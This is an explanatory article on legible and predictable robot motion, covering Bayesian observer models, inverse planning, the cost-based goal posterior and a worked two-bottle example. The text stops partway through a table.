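# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion: Definitions, Scores and Tests with People

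## Two inferences an observer makes, and the two definitions

A robot hand reaches for one of two bottles standing close together on a table while a person across the table watches. The hand's motion is legible if she can tell early and confidently which bottle it is heading for. It is predictable if it matches what she would expect once she knows which bottle that is. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined each property mathematically and argued that the two are different and often contradictory, though most roboticists had for years assumed that a robot with one would have the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the argument at greater length.

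Most robots move only to get a job done, which is enough for an industrial arm that works alone. But a person clearing a table with a robot has to work out, while the arm is still moving, which cup it is reaching for, so that she can pick up a different one.

### One reach, step by step

A trajectory, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the path that the robot's configuration follows over time. An arm's configuration is the position of all its joints, but in the bottle example it can be treated as the position of the hand. A trajectory begins at a start S and ends at a goal G. The observer is the person watching, and the candidate goals are the goals she thinks the robot might have, here the left and right bottles. The true goal, G\*, is the right bottle. Partway through the reach, the observer has seen only a snippet of the trajectory, from S to the current configuration Q.

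She also has some idea of what a sensible reach looks like. Roboticists represent that idea with a cost function C, which assigns a higher number to a trajectory the more inefficient she would find it. If she thinks a hand should take the shortest path, C is the length of the path.

To get from the motion to the goal she needs one piece of arithmetic, Bayes' rule. It turns the question "how likely is this motion, if the goal is G?" into the question "how likely is goal G, now that I have seen this motion?":

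P(G | ξ) = P(ξ | G) × P(G) / P(ξ)

P(G) is the probability she gave the goal before the hand moved, and P(ξ) is how likely she thought the motion was overall, whichever bottle the robot was reaching for. As an example, suppose the bottles stand so close together that direct reaches to them start out the same way, and that the observer distinguishes three ways a reach can begin. The table gives made-up figures for the probability she assigns to each beginning, first if the robot is reaching for the right bottle and then if it is reaching for the left.

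| How the reach begins | If the goal is the right bottle | If the goal is the left bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bowed out to the right | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bowed out to the left | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Before the hand moves, she thinks the two bottles are equally likely. If the hand goes straight ahead, she stays at 50%, because that beginning is equally likely for both bottles. If the hand bows out to the right, the two products are 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 for the right bottle and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the left. The first is 90% of the total, so she is now 90% sure of the right bottle. The bowed motion is more informative than the straight one, though she did not much expect to see it.

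### How people read actions

The idea that an observer reasons in two directions comes from developmental psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, illustrate it with a friend in a kitchen. An observer who sees her actions as coffee making will expect a cup of coffee before long, which is an action-to-goal inference. The observer can then make a goal-to-action inference and expect her to get water, heat it, and put coffee into a cup or a filter. People switch between the two all the time. If the friend reaches for the tea bags, the observer expects tea instead. Csibra and Gergely still insist on the distinction because the two inferences require different computations.

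Neither inference has a unique answer. A person who wants to make coffee could do it in many ways, including by first planting a coffee bush in the garden. Inferring a goal from an action is also ambiguous. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Csibra and Gergely call these inverse problems. An observer can solve them only by adding an assumption, much as the human visual system assumes that light comes from above to judge whether a surface bulges or dips. That assumption gives the wrong answer when artificial light comes from below.

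Csibra and Gergely consider three ways an observer might interpret actions. She might expect an action to end the way similar actions ended before, but this doesn't help with an action she has never seen. She might imagine what she would do in the actor's place, or what would make her act as it does, but this works only for actors with bodies and habits like her own. Or she might assume that the actor takes the most efficient way to its goal that the circumstances allow, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. Under this principle, an observer who knows the goal expects the efficient path to it, and one who has seen only part of the motion asks which end state that motion would bring about efficiently. The principle is also the obvious choice for robotics, since most people don't know robot arms well and aren't built like them.

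The best-known evidence for the principle comes from babies. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used a habituation procedure. They repeatedly showed infants a computer animation of a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach another ball, then timed how long the infants looked at variations on it. A longer look counts as a sign of surprise. The variations had no obstacle, and the ball either made the same jump as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had cared only about novelty, they should have looked longer at the straight approach, because they had already seen the jump many times.

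Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same result for nine-month-olds and describes a control condition in which the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the beginning, so the jump never served any purpose. Infants who had watched that version gave no sign in the test of expecting the straight path, so a preference for straight lines alone does not explain the result. Infants in the main condition seem to have worked out what the jump was for and noticed that it was no longer necessary.

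Later findings support this. In *Better Together*, a study of 14-month-olds, infants looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the harder of two routes to a goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that infants of six to eight months looked longer at a person who needlessly moved things aside before reaching for an object than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle in a way no human arm can. If efficiency matters more to observers than anatomy, robots may not need to move like humans to meet observers' expectations.

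Premack and Premack found the 1995 data interesting but argued that they do not support Gergely and colleagues' interpretation, that a one-year-old attributes intentions to a rational agent. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) proposed a weaker interpretation, that an infant could form the same expectations from the obstacle and the end state alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. The weaker interpretation is enough for motion planning, which requires only that observers expect efficient motion, whether or not they think the robot has a mind.

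Findings from babies watching balls may not apply to adults watching robots. Csibra and Gergely warn that an observer who misjudges the constraints on an actor will predict the wrong action or infer the wrong goal, and few people know which way of reaching is efficient for an arm with seven joints.

### "Legible" and "predictable" before 2013

Roboticists used "predictable" and "legible" long before anyone tied them to these two inferences. "Predictable" meant expected, and everybody considered it a good thing, but authors rarely defined it. "Legible" was borrowed from writing, and authors usually explained it. Dragan and Srinivasa surveyed these explanations and found that nearly all of them were about expressing intent, so that observers can recognise, infer or understand what the robot is going to do.

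Earlier work did not separate legibility from predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa say several groups assumed that a robot that moves as people expect will thereby make its intentions clear. The groups are those of Rachid Alami, whose *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning* described planners that take the human partner's abilities into account; Michael Beetz, who worked on robots that handle household objects; and Thibault Kruse, who worked on robots that navigate among moving people. The assumption also shaped the methods used to make motion legible. Some groups had robots learn from human demonstrations, which makes the motion more familiar. Others kept the motion where the person could see it, or borrowed techniques from animated film, such as having a character wind up before it acts. None of these methods directly optimizes the probability that the observer infers the right goal.

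In *Towards Legible Robot Navigation*, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2013) combined both ideas in a single definition, taken from their earlier papers. They call robot behaviour legible if a person can infer the robot's next actions, goals and intentions from it and it also fulfils her expectations. They reviewed 18 articles on legible behaviour and collected the advice in them, which was to make robots move in human-like, stereotyped, efficient and visible ways, to add gestures such as gaze, and to respect social conventions. They summarised Beetz and colleagues as claiming that stereotyped motion is predictable "and thus legible". Their main recommendation for a wheeled robot was to drive straight towards its goal as far as possible.

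A definition that combines two requirements doesn't help a designer choose between motions that each meet only one. With two bottles side by side, the straight reach matches what the observer expects but doesn't show which bottle is the goal, and the bowed reach shows the goal but is unexpected, so neither is legible in the combined sense. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch knew that their advice conflicted with the 2013 results on robot arms. They suspected that an arm with nobody in its way is a different case from a robot that may cross a person's path, and left the question for further research.

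Dragan and Srinivasa explain the difference using handwriting. A person who writes legibly tries to make the words clear to someone else. Predictable writing follows the person's old habits and takes minimal effort, producing the everyday scrawl that friends would expect to find in that person's diary.

### The two definitions

Dragan and Srinivasa define legible motion as motion that "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal", and predictable motion as motion that "matches what an observer would expect, given the goal". Each definition comes with a function that represents the observer's inference.

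For legibility the function is I_L. It takes a snippet of a trajectory and returns a goal:

I_L(snippet from S to Q) = G

I_L is the action-to-goal inference, where the action is a trajectory. A motion is legible if I_L returns the correct goal when the observer has seen only a snippet of the trajectory, and it is more legible if she needs a shorter snippet. The simplest way to define I_L is to assume that the observer picks the most probable candidate goal given the snippet.

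For predictability the function is I_P, which runs the other way. It takes a goal and returns a whole trajectory:

I_P(G) = trajectory from S to G

In the goal-to-action inference, an observer who knows the robot's goal expects a particular reach before the robot moves. The robot's motion is predictable to the extent that it comes close to that reach. Under the principle of rational action, the observer expects the reach with the lowest cost C.

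Legibility assumes an observer who does not yet know the robot's goal, and predictability assumes one who does. If the person at the table has just asked the robot for the right-hand bottle, she already knows the goal, and a reach that bows out to the side will only look odd. If she has not asked for anything, the bow shows her which bottle the robot is reaching for. A designer therefore has to consider what people near the robot already know before deciding how it should move.

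The word "correct" in the first definition also matters. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) includes a planned path that first heads for a decoy, then curves round to its true goal. Someone watching the first half would quickly and confidently infer the wrong goal. The path is highly legible with respect to the decoy and very illegible with respect to the true goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa note that the definition also applies to gestures such as pointing and waving if one replaces the goal with the gesture's intended outcome. A pointing gesture is then legible if onlookers can quickly tell which object it indicates.

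### The same pair as two conditional probabilities

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) state the contrast compactly in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion), the probability of the true goal given what the observer has seen, while predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the true goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) gives the same definitions and applies the ideas to a motion generator that learns to turn random noise into trajectories.

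In the table of made-up figures, maximising predictability means choosing the beginning with the largest number in the true goal's column. That is the straight reach, at 0.90, and the other columns don't affect the choice. Maximising legibility means choosing the beginning whose row gives the true goal the largest share of that row's total. That is the reach bowed to the right, where the right bottle has 0.09 out of 0.10. Legibility depends only on this share, so the numbers in the row can be large or small.

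Maximising P(goal | motion), as the compact form does, is useful only when applied to snippets of a motion, especially early ones. Once a hand has closed around the right bottle, its goal is clear whatever route it took, so the probability is close to 1 for every completed reach. Goyal and colleagues therefore work with partial trajectories and give the earlier time steps more weight. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) measure predictability on the completed motion, and legibility moment by moment on the motion so far, with an average that rewards early recognition.

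### When the two agree and when they part

Bayes' rule gives the conditions under which one motion can have both properties. Write G′ for a rival goal, such as the left bottle. If one divides Bayes' rule for the true goal by Bayes' rule for the rival, the term P(ξ) cancels, and what remains is

P(G\* | ξ) / P(G′ | ξ) = [P(ξ | G\*) / P(ξ | G′)] × [P(G\*) / P(G′)]

The left side is the observer's odds on the true goal after she has seen the motion. The last factor on the right is her odds beforehand, which the robot cannot change by moving. The robot can increase the middle factor by making its motion more likely given the true goal (that is, more predictable) or less likely given the rival. If moving away from the rival makes the motion less predictable, the odds still improve as long as P(ξ | G′) falls by a larger proportion than P(ξ | G\*).

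Goyal and colleagues state that the two maximisations coincide when P(ξ | G), for the efficient motion ξ towards the true goal, is close to zero under every other goal G. Their example is a robot in a corridor whose possible destinations are the two ends. The efficient way to one end is a very inefficient way to the other, so a robot that takes it is both predictable and legible. The same is true of the bottles if somebody moves them to opposite ends of the table. Suppose a direct reach to the right now has a probability of 0.90 if the robot wants the right bottle and 0.001 if it wants the left one. An observer who began at 50% is then 99.9% sure of the right bottle almost as soon as the hand moves, and exaggerating the reach would add nothing useful.

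In such scenes, many roundabout reaches would be as legible as the direct one, but all of them would be less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa think that scenes like this explain the older assumption. When only one goal could account for an expected motion, the observer infers that goal at once, so it is natural to conclude that expected motion is always clear.

Predictability and legibility call for different motions in an ambiguous scene, where the efficient path to the true goal also looks like a path to another goal, as with two bottles side by side. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the equivalent case of a reach towards one of two adjacent targets. The straight line is efficient and predictable but ambiguous, while a curve that deviates early is less efficient and more legible. In the made-up figures, curving the reach lowers predictability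 from 0.90 to 0.09 and raises the observer's confidence in the right bottle from 50% to 90%.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes the observer's reaction here in terms of surprise. The motion has to be unpredictable in general, so that she looks for an explanation, and more predictable once she knows the true goal, so that the goal explains it. Before she knows which bottle the robot is after, she gives a reach bowed to the right a probability of 0.05, the average of 0.09 and 0.01 in the table. Once she knows it is the right bottle, the probability rises to 0.09, a factor of 1.8. By Bayes' rule, seeing this reach raises her confidence in the right bottle by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.9. The straight reach has a probability of 0.90 before and after, so knowing the goal does not help explain it.

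Whether a scene is ambiguous depends on the candidate goals as much as on the layout. A pedestrian walking towards the robot in the corridor may want to know on which side it will pass her rather than which end it is going to. The candidates are then "left" and "right", and a robot that drives straight down the middle is as uninformative as the hand between the bottles. Goyal and colleagues built their hallway experiments around this difference.

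Neither legibility nor predictability implies the other, and a motion can have both, one or neither. A direct reach to an isolated bottle has both. A direct reach into a cluster of bottles is predictable but not legible, while a reach that swings wide of the cluster to pick out the bottle at its edge is legible but not predictable. A hand that drifts one way, stops and jerks back has neither property. Pagliarani and colleagues add cases from outside the laboratory. An assistive arm may carry a cup well without indicating whether it is about to hand the cup over or put it down. A robot whose goal is plain can still violate expectations if it jitters or abruptly changes its plan.

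Lichtenthäler and Kirsch doubted that any of this matters when robots drive around people. In *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* (2014), they renamed legibility "goal-predictability" and predictability "trajectory-predictability", and re-examined data from an earlier experiment. Sixteen people had watched simulated videos of a robot whose path crossed a person's in an office. The twelve videos covered every combination of three destination tables and four navigation methods. Each video paused just before the crossing, and the participants predicted which table the robot was heading for and how it would change direction.

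One method had the highest share of correct answers on both questions, 83% for the table and 69% for the direction, and another had the lowest on both, 67% and 44%. Across all the answers, success on the two questions had a weak positive correlation of 0.16. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch concluded that the factors are related and not contradictory, but called the study a pilot with few participants.

The result does little to weaken the 2013 claim. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch suggest that the outcomes differed partly because Dragan and colleagues had generated each motion by optimising one of the two properties, whereas the four navigation methods differed mainly in how they reacted to the person. The measure was also flawed, because participants had to guess the robot's direction without knowing its goal, so the question did not isolate the goal-to-action inference. Anyone who had guessed the right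 table had a better chance of guessing the direction, which alone could produce a positive correlation. A weak correlation over a mixture of scenes is also what one would expect if the two properties agree in most scenes and conflict in the ambiguous ones.

The pilot also found that people who guessed the robot's direction correctly tended to rate it as safer, more comfortable and more reliable, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.28. Guessing the right table had no significant correlation with any of the three ratings. The evidence is weak because the pilot had only sixteen participants, but it suggests that people who share a floor with a robot may care more about what it does next than about where it ends up.

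## How the observer's inferences are modelled

The bottle example so far uses made-up probabilities for three ways of beginning a reach. A robot needs a rule that produces such probabilities for any snippet in any scene, and the rule has to describe the person watching, because she makes the inferences. Dragan and Srinivasa build such an observer model from the cost function C.

### Inverse planning

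In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) present the idea that people understand actions by running a planner backwards. A planner works out which actions reach a given goal efficiently, and inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to observed actions to find the goals that would have led a planner to choose them. They introduce the idea with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be wandering, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand.

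In a test of the idea, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They were told that the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In one pair of animations, the dot took the same path round a wall, which was solid in one and had a gap in the other. When the wall was solid, people thought goals A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed it. When there was a gap, they rated B much less likely early on, presumably because a dot bound for B would have gone through. People's inferences from a movement therefore depend on what else the mover could have done.

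### From costs to probabilities

The observer model begins with the principle of rational action, and so with an observer who expects the trajectory with the lowest C. In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost that adds up squared speed:

C(ξ) = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

Here ξ′(t) is the velocity at time t. If the robot has a fixed time for its reach, a straight line at constant speed gives the lowest total, because any detour or change in speed raises it.

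This assumption is too strict by itself. An observer who gave every other trajectory a probability of zero could make nothing of a hand that strayed by a millimetre. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis, therefore supposes only that the observer expects the robot's trajectories to have some average cost K. Many probability distributions have that average. To choose among them she applies the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution, the one that adds no preferences beyond the average itself. The result is

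P(ξ) ∝ exp(−λ C(ξ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The number λ depends on K. If K is the lowest cost possible, λ is infinite and the observer is certain of the best trajectory. A higher K makes λ smaller, and at λ = 0 she thinks every trajectory equally probable. Dragan absorbs λ into C, which amounts to choosing the unit of cost so that each extra unit makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less probable:

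P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

The maximum entropy assumption lets the observer make sense of imperfect motion while still treating efficient motion as more likely. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to learn what drivers care about from the routes they take. Earlier models had assigned probabilities turn by turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first street. A turn-by-turn model gives half the probability to the route with its own first street and a quarter to each of the others, only because of where the routes fork. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

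Ziebart and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance on average, against 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model. This modest gain concerns how people drive, and only experiments with observers can show what people expect of a robot arm. Baker and colleagues tested observers, but their model assigns probabilities action by action. Dragan and Srinivasa thus combine inverse planning with a probability rule from a different problem.

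### Working back to the goal

For a snippet that runs from S to the current configuration Q, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | snippet) ∝ P(snippet | G) × P(G)

If the observer has no earlier information, P(G) can be the same for every candidate goal. The harder term is P(snippet | G), because a snippet is only the beginning of a trajectory and could continue in endless ways. Dragan and Srinivasa take all the trajectories from S to G and ask what share of their total probability belongs to those that begin with the snippet:

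P(snippet | G) = [total P of trajectories from S to G that begin with the snippet] / [total P of all trajectories from S to G]

Following Ziebart and colleagues, they then assume that the probabilities of successive parts multiply. This holds whenever the cost of a whole trajectory is the sum of the costs of its parts, since exp(−a − b) = exp(−a) × exp(−b). Every trajectory in the top total begins with the same snippet, so its probability can move out in front:

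P(snippet | G) ∝ exp(−C(snippet)) × [total of exp(−C) over all ways from Q to G] / [total of exp(−C) over all ways from S to G]

This simplification prevents the modelled observer from having any expectations about how the parts fit together. For example, the squared-speed cost adds no penalty when a hand moving right at Q turns sharply left there. Her inference therefore depends on where the hand is, but not on which way it is heading at that moment.

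The two remaining totals are integrals over infinitely many trajectories. Laplace's method replaces each of them with a term that depends on the best trajectory alone. Because exp(−C) falls quickly as cost rises, the best trajectory and its close neighbours supply most of the total. Around the best trajectory one approximates C by a quadratic function, shaped like a bowl. The integral then becomes the volume under a bell curve, for which there is a standard formula:

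total of exp(−C) over all ways from X to Y ≈ k × exp(−lowest cost from X to Y)

The factor k reflects the width of the bowl. If C really is quadratic, k is the same for every goal and drops out. The lowest cost from Q to a goal G is the cost-to-go, V_G(Q), and the lowest cost from the start is V_G(S). Substituting them gives

P(G | snippet) ∝ exp(−C(snippet) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Dividing the formula's value for each goal by the total over all candidate goals gives the goal posterior, whose probabilities add up to 1. The formula's numerator contains the cost of reaching G by way of the snippet, assuming that the robot finishes as efficiently as it can from Q. Its denominator contains the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. Comparing the two shows how efficient it is to reach G by way of the motion the observer has seen. If the cost by way of the snippet is much higher than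 the lowest cost from the start, G is probably not the goal.

Suppose the direct path to either bottle is 10 units long. The hand curves to the right, and after travelling 4 units it is 7 from the right bottle and 9 from the left. The full path would be 11 units to the right bottle, a detour of 1, or 13 to the left, a detour of 3. The two likelihoods are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−3) = 0.05. If the observer began undecided, she is now 88% sure the hand is reaching for the right bottle.

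The same comparison explains the effect of a gap in the wall. The gap shortens the best route from the start to B, so going round the wall becomes a bigger detour for B, and B's probability falls.

### What the Laplace step assumes

Most motion planners need a cost that also penalises coming close to obstacles. Such a cost is not quadratic, so Laplace's method can give the wrong probabilities. For example, a vase might stand between the hand and the left bottle, with two equally good ways round it, while only one good way leads to the right bottle. The hand reaches a point shared by the best path to the right bottle and one of the two best paths to the left. A hand bound for the left bottle would have gone round the other side of the vase half the time, so the exact calculation gives the left bottle a probability of one third. Laplace's method includes only one way round the vase and makes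 the bottles equally likely.

There is slight evidence that people take such alternatives into account. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, showed participants two nearly identical maps with a robot's plan drawn on each. One map allowed more routes to the goal than the other. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the plan scored an average of 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other. The analysis included only 22 people's answers, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04). But it is in the direction that the full totals predict, and a formula that keeps only the best trajectory with a constant k cannot reproduce it.

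Even when there is only one way to reach each goal, the width of the bowl may differ between goals. A narrow shelf leaves little room to vary the motion towards a bottle at the back, so the factor k is smaller for that bottle than for one in the open. Dragan keeps these factors in her derivation until she assumes a quadratic cost, which eliminates them.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, independently used the Laplace approximation to learn a robot's objectives from an expert's demonstrations. They expand around the path the expert took, whether or not it is the best one. In their setting, the approximation assumes that the expert improved on nearby alternatives without searching through all possible plans, which they point out demands less of the expert than global optimality. Dragan and Srinivasa expand around the best trajectory,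 so their version still requires finding it.

For a robot with few degrees of freedom, such as a wheeled base on a flat floor, one can avoid the approximation by using soft-maximum value iteration, which works backwards from the goal through a grid of configurations and adds up the contributions of all trajectories. For an arm with seven joints, a grid with 100 positions per joint would have 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, cells. Dragan therefore uses Laplace's method in high-dimensional spaces, where its assumptions are hardest to meet. The hand's position depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles, so a cost that is quadratic in the hand's movement is not quadratic in the joints' movement. When there are obstacles, a planner may also settle on a trajectory that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It then overstates V_G(Q), which makes the goal look less likely than it should.

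### The cost that cancels

A more exact calculation would not remove a stranger feature of this observer. The term exp(−C(snippet)) is the same for every goal, because the hand has made the same movement whichever bottle it is after. When one divides by the total over all goals, the term appears in every part of the fraction and cancels. What remains is

P(G | snippet) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

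The exponent measures progress, which is how much lower the cost of reaching G is from the current configuration than from the start. In the example, the hand has made 3 units of progress towards the right bottle and 1 towards the left, and exp(3) is 88% of exp(3) + exp(1), as before. The 4 units of cost from the motion so far do not affect the result.

The snippet's cost cancels because the probabilities of the parts are multiplied and all goals share one cost function. Laplace's method does not cause the cancellation, since the snippet's cost is already outside both totals when the method is applied. Ziebart and colleagues use the exact totals to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, and their formula also has no term for the cost of the road already travelled. In her thesis, Dragan at first allows each goal its own cost function. An observer might, for instance,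 expect a robot to move slowly and keep its hand level if it is about to pour from a full cup, and to move freely if it is only putting the cup down. The snippet's cost would then differ between the goals and would count as evidence. The standard formula loses this evidence by assuming a single C for all goals.

As a result, the modelled observer uses only where the robot started and where it is now. Suppose the hand first circles the table, hovers over the left bottle and then arrives at the same Q, at a cost of 20 instead of 4. The detours are now 17 for the right bottle and 19 for the left. Both likelihoods are very small, but their ratio has not changed, so the observer is still 88% sure of the right bottle. She would have favoured the left bottle while the hand hovered over it, which lowers a score that averages over the whole motion but does not affect her inference at Q.

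The observer also never doubts the list of candidate goals, however odd the detour, because the probabilities on that list always add up to 1. If the hand swings far out to the right and away from the table, both bottles explain the motion poorly, but the right one explains it less poorly and gets most of the probability. Under the squared-speed cost, her confidence in the right bottle keeps growing as the hand moves further out.

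Dragan and Srinivasa recognise that people do not reason like this. Someone who sees very inefficient motion may decide that the robot is malfunctioning or is not pursuing any of the goals she had in mind, and experiments with observers support this. The models of Baker and colleagues also allow other explanations for a detour. Their simplest model has a single fixed goal, as the observer model for robot motion does, and can explain a detour only as noise in the agent's actions. A second model lets the agent change its goal along the way, and a third lets it visit a subgoal first. The model with changing goals matched people's judgements best in the experiment with the dots and walls. An observer who allows for a change of goal gives recent moves more weight than old ones, so the route matters to her as well as the endpoints.

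### A robot that is doing something else

The direct repair is to add one more hypothesis to the list, that the robot is doing something else. Let this hypothesis give every snippet the same small probability u, and let the observer give the hypothesis itself a small probability P(other) before the robot moves. Its contribution to Bayes' rule is w = u × P(other). The contribution of an ordinary goal still contains exp(−C(snippet)), but w does not, so the term no longer cancels. If one takes the constant of proportionality in P(snippet | G) to be 1, the posterior becomes

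P(G | snippet) = exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G) / [A + w × exp(C(snippet))]

where A is the total of exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G) over all the candidate goals. The snippet's cost is back, in a term that grows exponentially. While the motion is cheap, the extra term is negligible and the observer behaves as before. Once the motion has cost enough, the extra term swamps everything else.

The table continues the example with u = 0.001. The prior probability of "something else" is 1%, and the rest is divided equally between the bottles. The hand ends at the same Q in every row, and only the cost of getting there differs.

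| Cost of the snippet | Right bottle, closed list | Right bottle, repaired | Left bottle, repaired | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 88% | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 14 | 88% | 43% | 6% | 52% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 99.8% |

The right bottle remains about seven times as likely as the left in every row, because the new hypothesis lowers both probabilities by the same factor. The hypothesis changes only how much the observer trusts her list as a whole.

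Sreedharan and colleagues include a hypothesis of this kind. They work with plans made of discrete steps, and the observer has several models of the robot in mind, each of which may include its goals, abilities and costs. To these they add a model, M⁰, which gives the same small likelihood to every possible behaviour, as if the robot acted at random. By default, M⁰ has a lower prior probability than the other models. In a later version, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) point out that M⁰ is the exponential rule with its rationality parameter set to zero (λ = 0 above). They also describe earlier work on legibility, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, as the special case in which M⁰ has a prior of zero.

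Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an office robot that can move down, left or right on a grid but never up. The robot is fetching coffee, but the observer thinks it could be fetching either coffee or mail. Under the older definition, the robot should take a long detour that puts the mail out of reach, because mail then has zero probability and only coffee remains. But the detour is so inefficient for fetching coffee that M⁰, under which all paths are equally likely, explains it better. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that behaviour is also illegible when none of the observer's models can explain it. A better path is reasonably efficient for fetching coffee and still distinguishes that goal from fetching mail.

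The extra hypothesis takes little probability from the known goals when the robot behaves sensibly. In a calculation for a similar grid, Sreedharan and colleagues give coffee and mail prior weights of 0.445 each and M⁰ a weight of 0.01. The grid has about 23 feasible paths, and M⁰ gives each a probability of about 0.0435. The known goals together hold 99.1% of the probability after five sensible steps that fit both goals, and 99.0% after five that fit only coffee.

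On a grid, the designer can calculate u by counting the paths and dividing by their number. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the designer has to choose u, and no value is obviously right. The choice matters less than one might expect because the snippet's cost enters through an exponential. In the example, "something else" becomes more probable than the two bottles combined at a cost of about 14. Raising its prior from 1% to 10% lowers that cost to about 11.5, and lowering the prior to 0.1% raises it to about 16.

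A random robot is also a crude model of what a puzzled person thinks. She may suspect something specific, such as that the robot wants a third object, and M⁰ does not specify what that might be. Sreedharan and colleagues note that if she works with the robot repeatedly, it may have to find out which new hypothesis she has formed. They add that a person who knows the robot is trying to communicate may forgive an inefficient path because she takes it as a signal. The robot would then have to model an observer who is herself modelling the robot's beliefs about her, and reasoning about such nested beliefs quickly becomes hard.

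Recent work has only partly adopted this repair. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) plan for a robot whose observer sees only some of what it does. They update the observer's beliefs as Baker and colleagues do, and add a "virtual" goal that stands for random behaviour. They use the virtual goal in their criterion for behaviour that seems purposeful, but their legibility criterion uses only the real goals. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) keeps the original closed list of goals, and the snippet's cost appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its posterior, so it cancels.

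Dragan and Srinivasa also keep the closed list, but they restrict the robot to a trust region of trajectories whose C does not exceed a limit β. The C of any snippet of such a trajectory is also at most β, so the extra term in the repaired formula could not exceed w × exp(β). A low enough β therefore restricts the robot to motions for which the closed list and the repaired one give nearly the same answer.

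## The two scores, with a worked example

The observer model gives a probability to every trajectory and, at each moment of a motion, to every candidate goal. To compare two motions, a planner needs a single number for each property. Dragan and Srinivasa write the two scores as

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | snippet up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where both integrals run from the start of the motion, at time 0, to its end, at time T.

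The predictability score is the observer model's probability for a trajectory, without the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Because C is never negative, the score lies between 0 and 1.

The legibility score is a weighted average over time of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, where f(t) is the weight on each moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, which falls steadily from T at the start to zero at the end. The score is divided by ∫ f(t) dt, so a motion that kept the observer 80% sure of the true goal throughout would score 0.8. With this weight, the first half of the motion counts for three quarters of the score and the last quarter for a sixteenth.

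### Two reaches for the right bottle

In this made-up example, the hand reaches for one of the two bottles. In each pair of coordinates (x, y), x is the sideways position and y is the distance forward, in units of 10 centimetres. The hand starts at S = (0, 0). The right bottle, at G\* = (1, 4), is the true goal, and the left bottle is at G′ = (−1, 4). The bottles are 20 centimetres apart and 40 centimetres in front of the hand. The reach takes one second, and the observer initially gives the two bottles equal probability.

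Under the squared-speed cost, C = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt, the cost-to-go from a configuration q with one second to travel is V_G(q) = ½|G − q|². The observer compares the progress the hand has made towards each bottle, and the difference is the logarithm of her odds on the right one:

log-odds = [V_G\*(S) − V_G\*(Q)] − [V_G′(S) − V_G′(Q)] = (Q − S) · (G\* − G′)

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the squared terms and leaves the dot product on the right. Since G\* − G′ = (2, 0), the log-odds are 2x, and her probability for the right bottle is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). The forward movement gives her no information, because it brings the hand equally close to both bottles.

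We can now compare a straight reach, x = t, with one that bulges to the right, x = t + 4t(1 − t). Both move forward at the same steady speed, with y = 4t.

| Time t | Straight: x | Straight: probability of right bottle | Bulging: x | Bulging: probability of right bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
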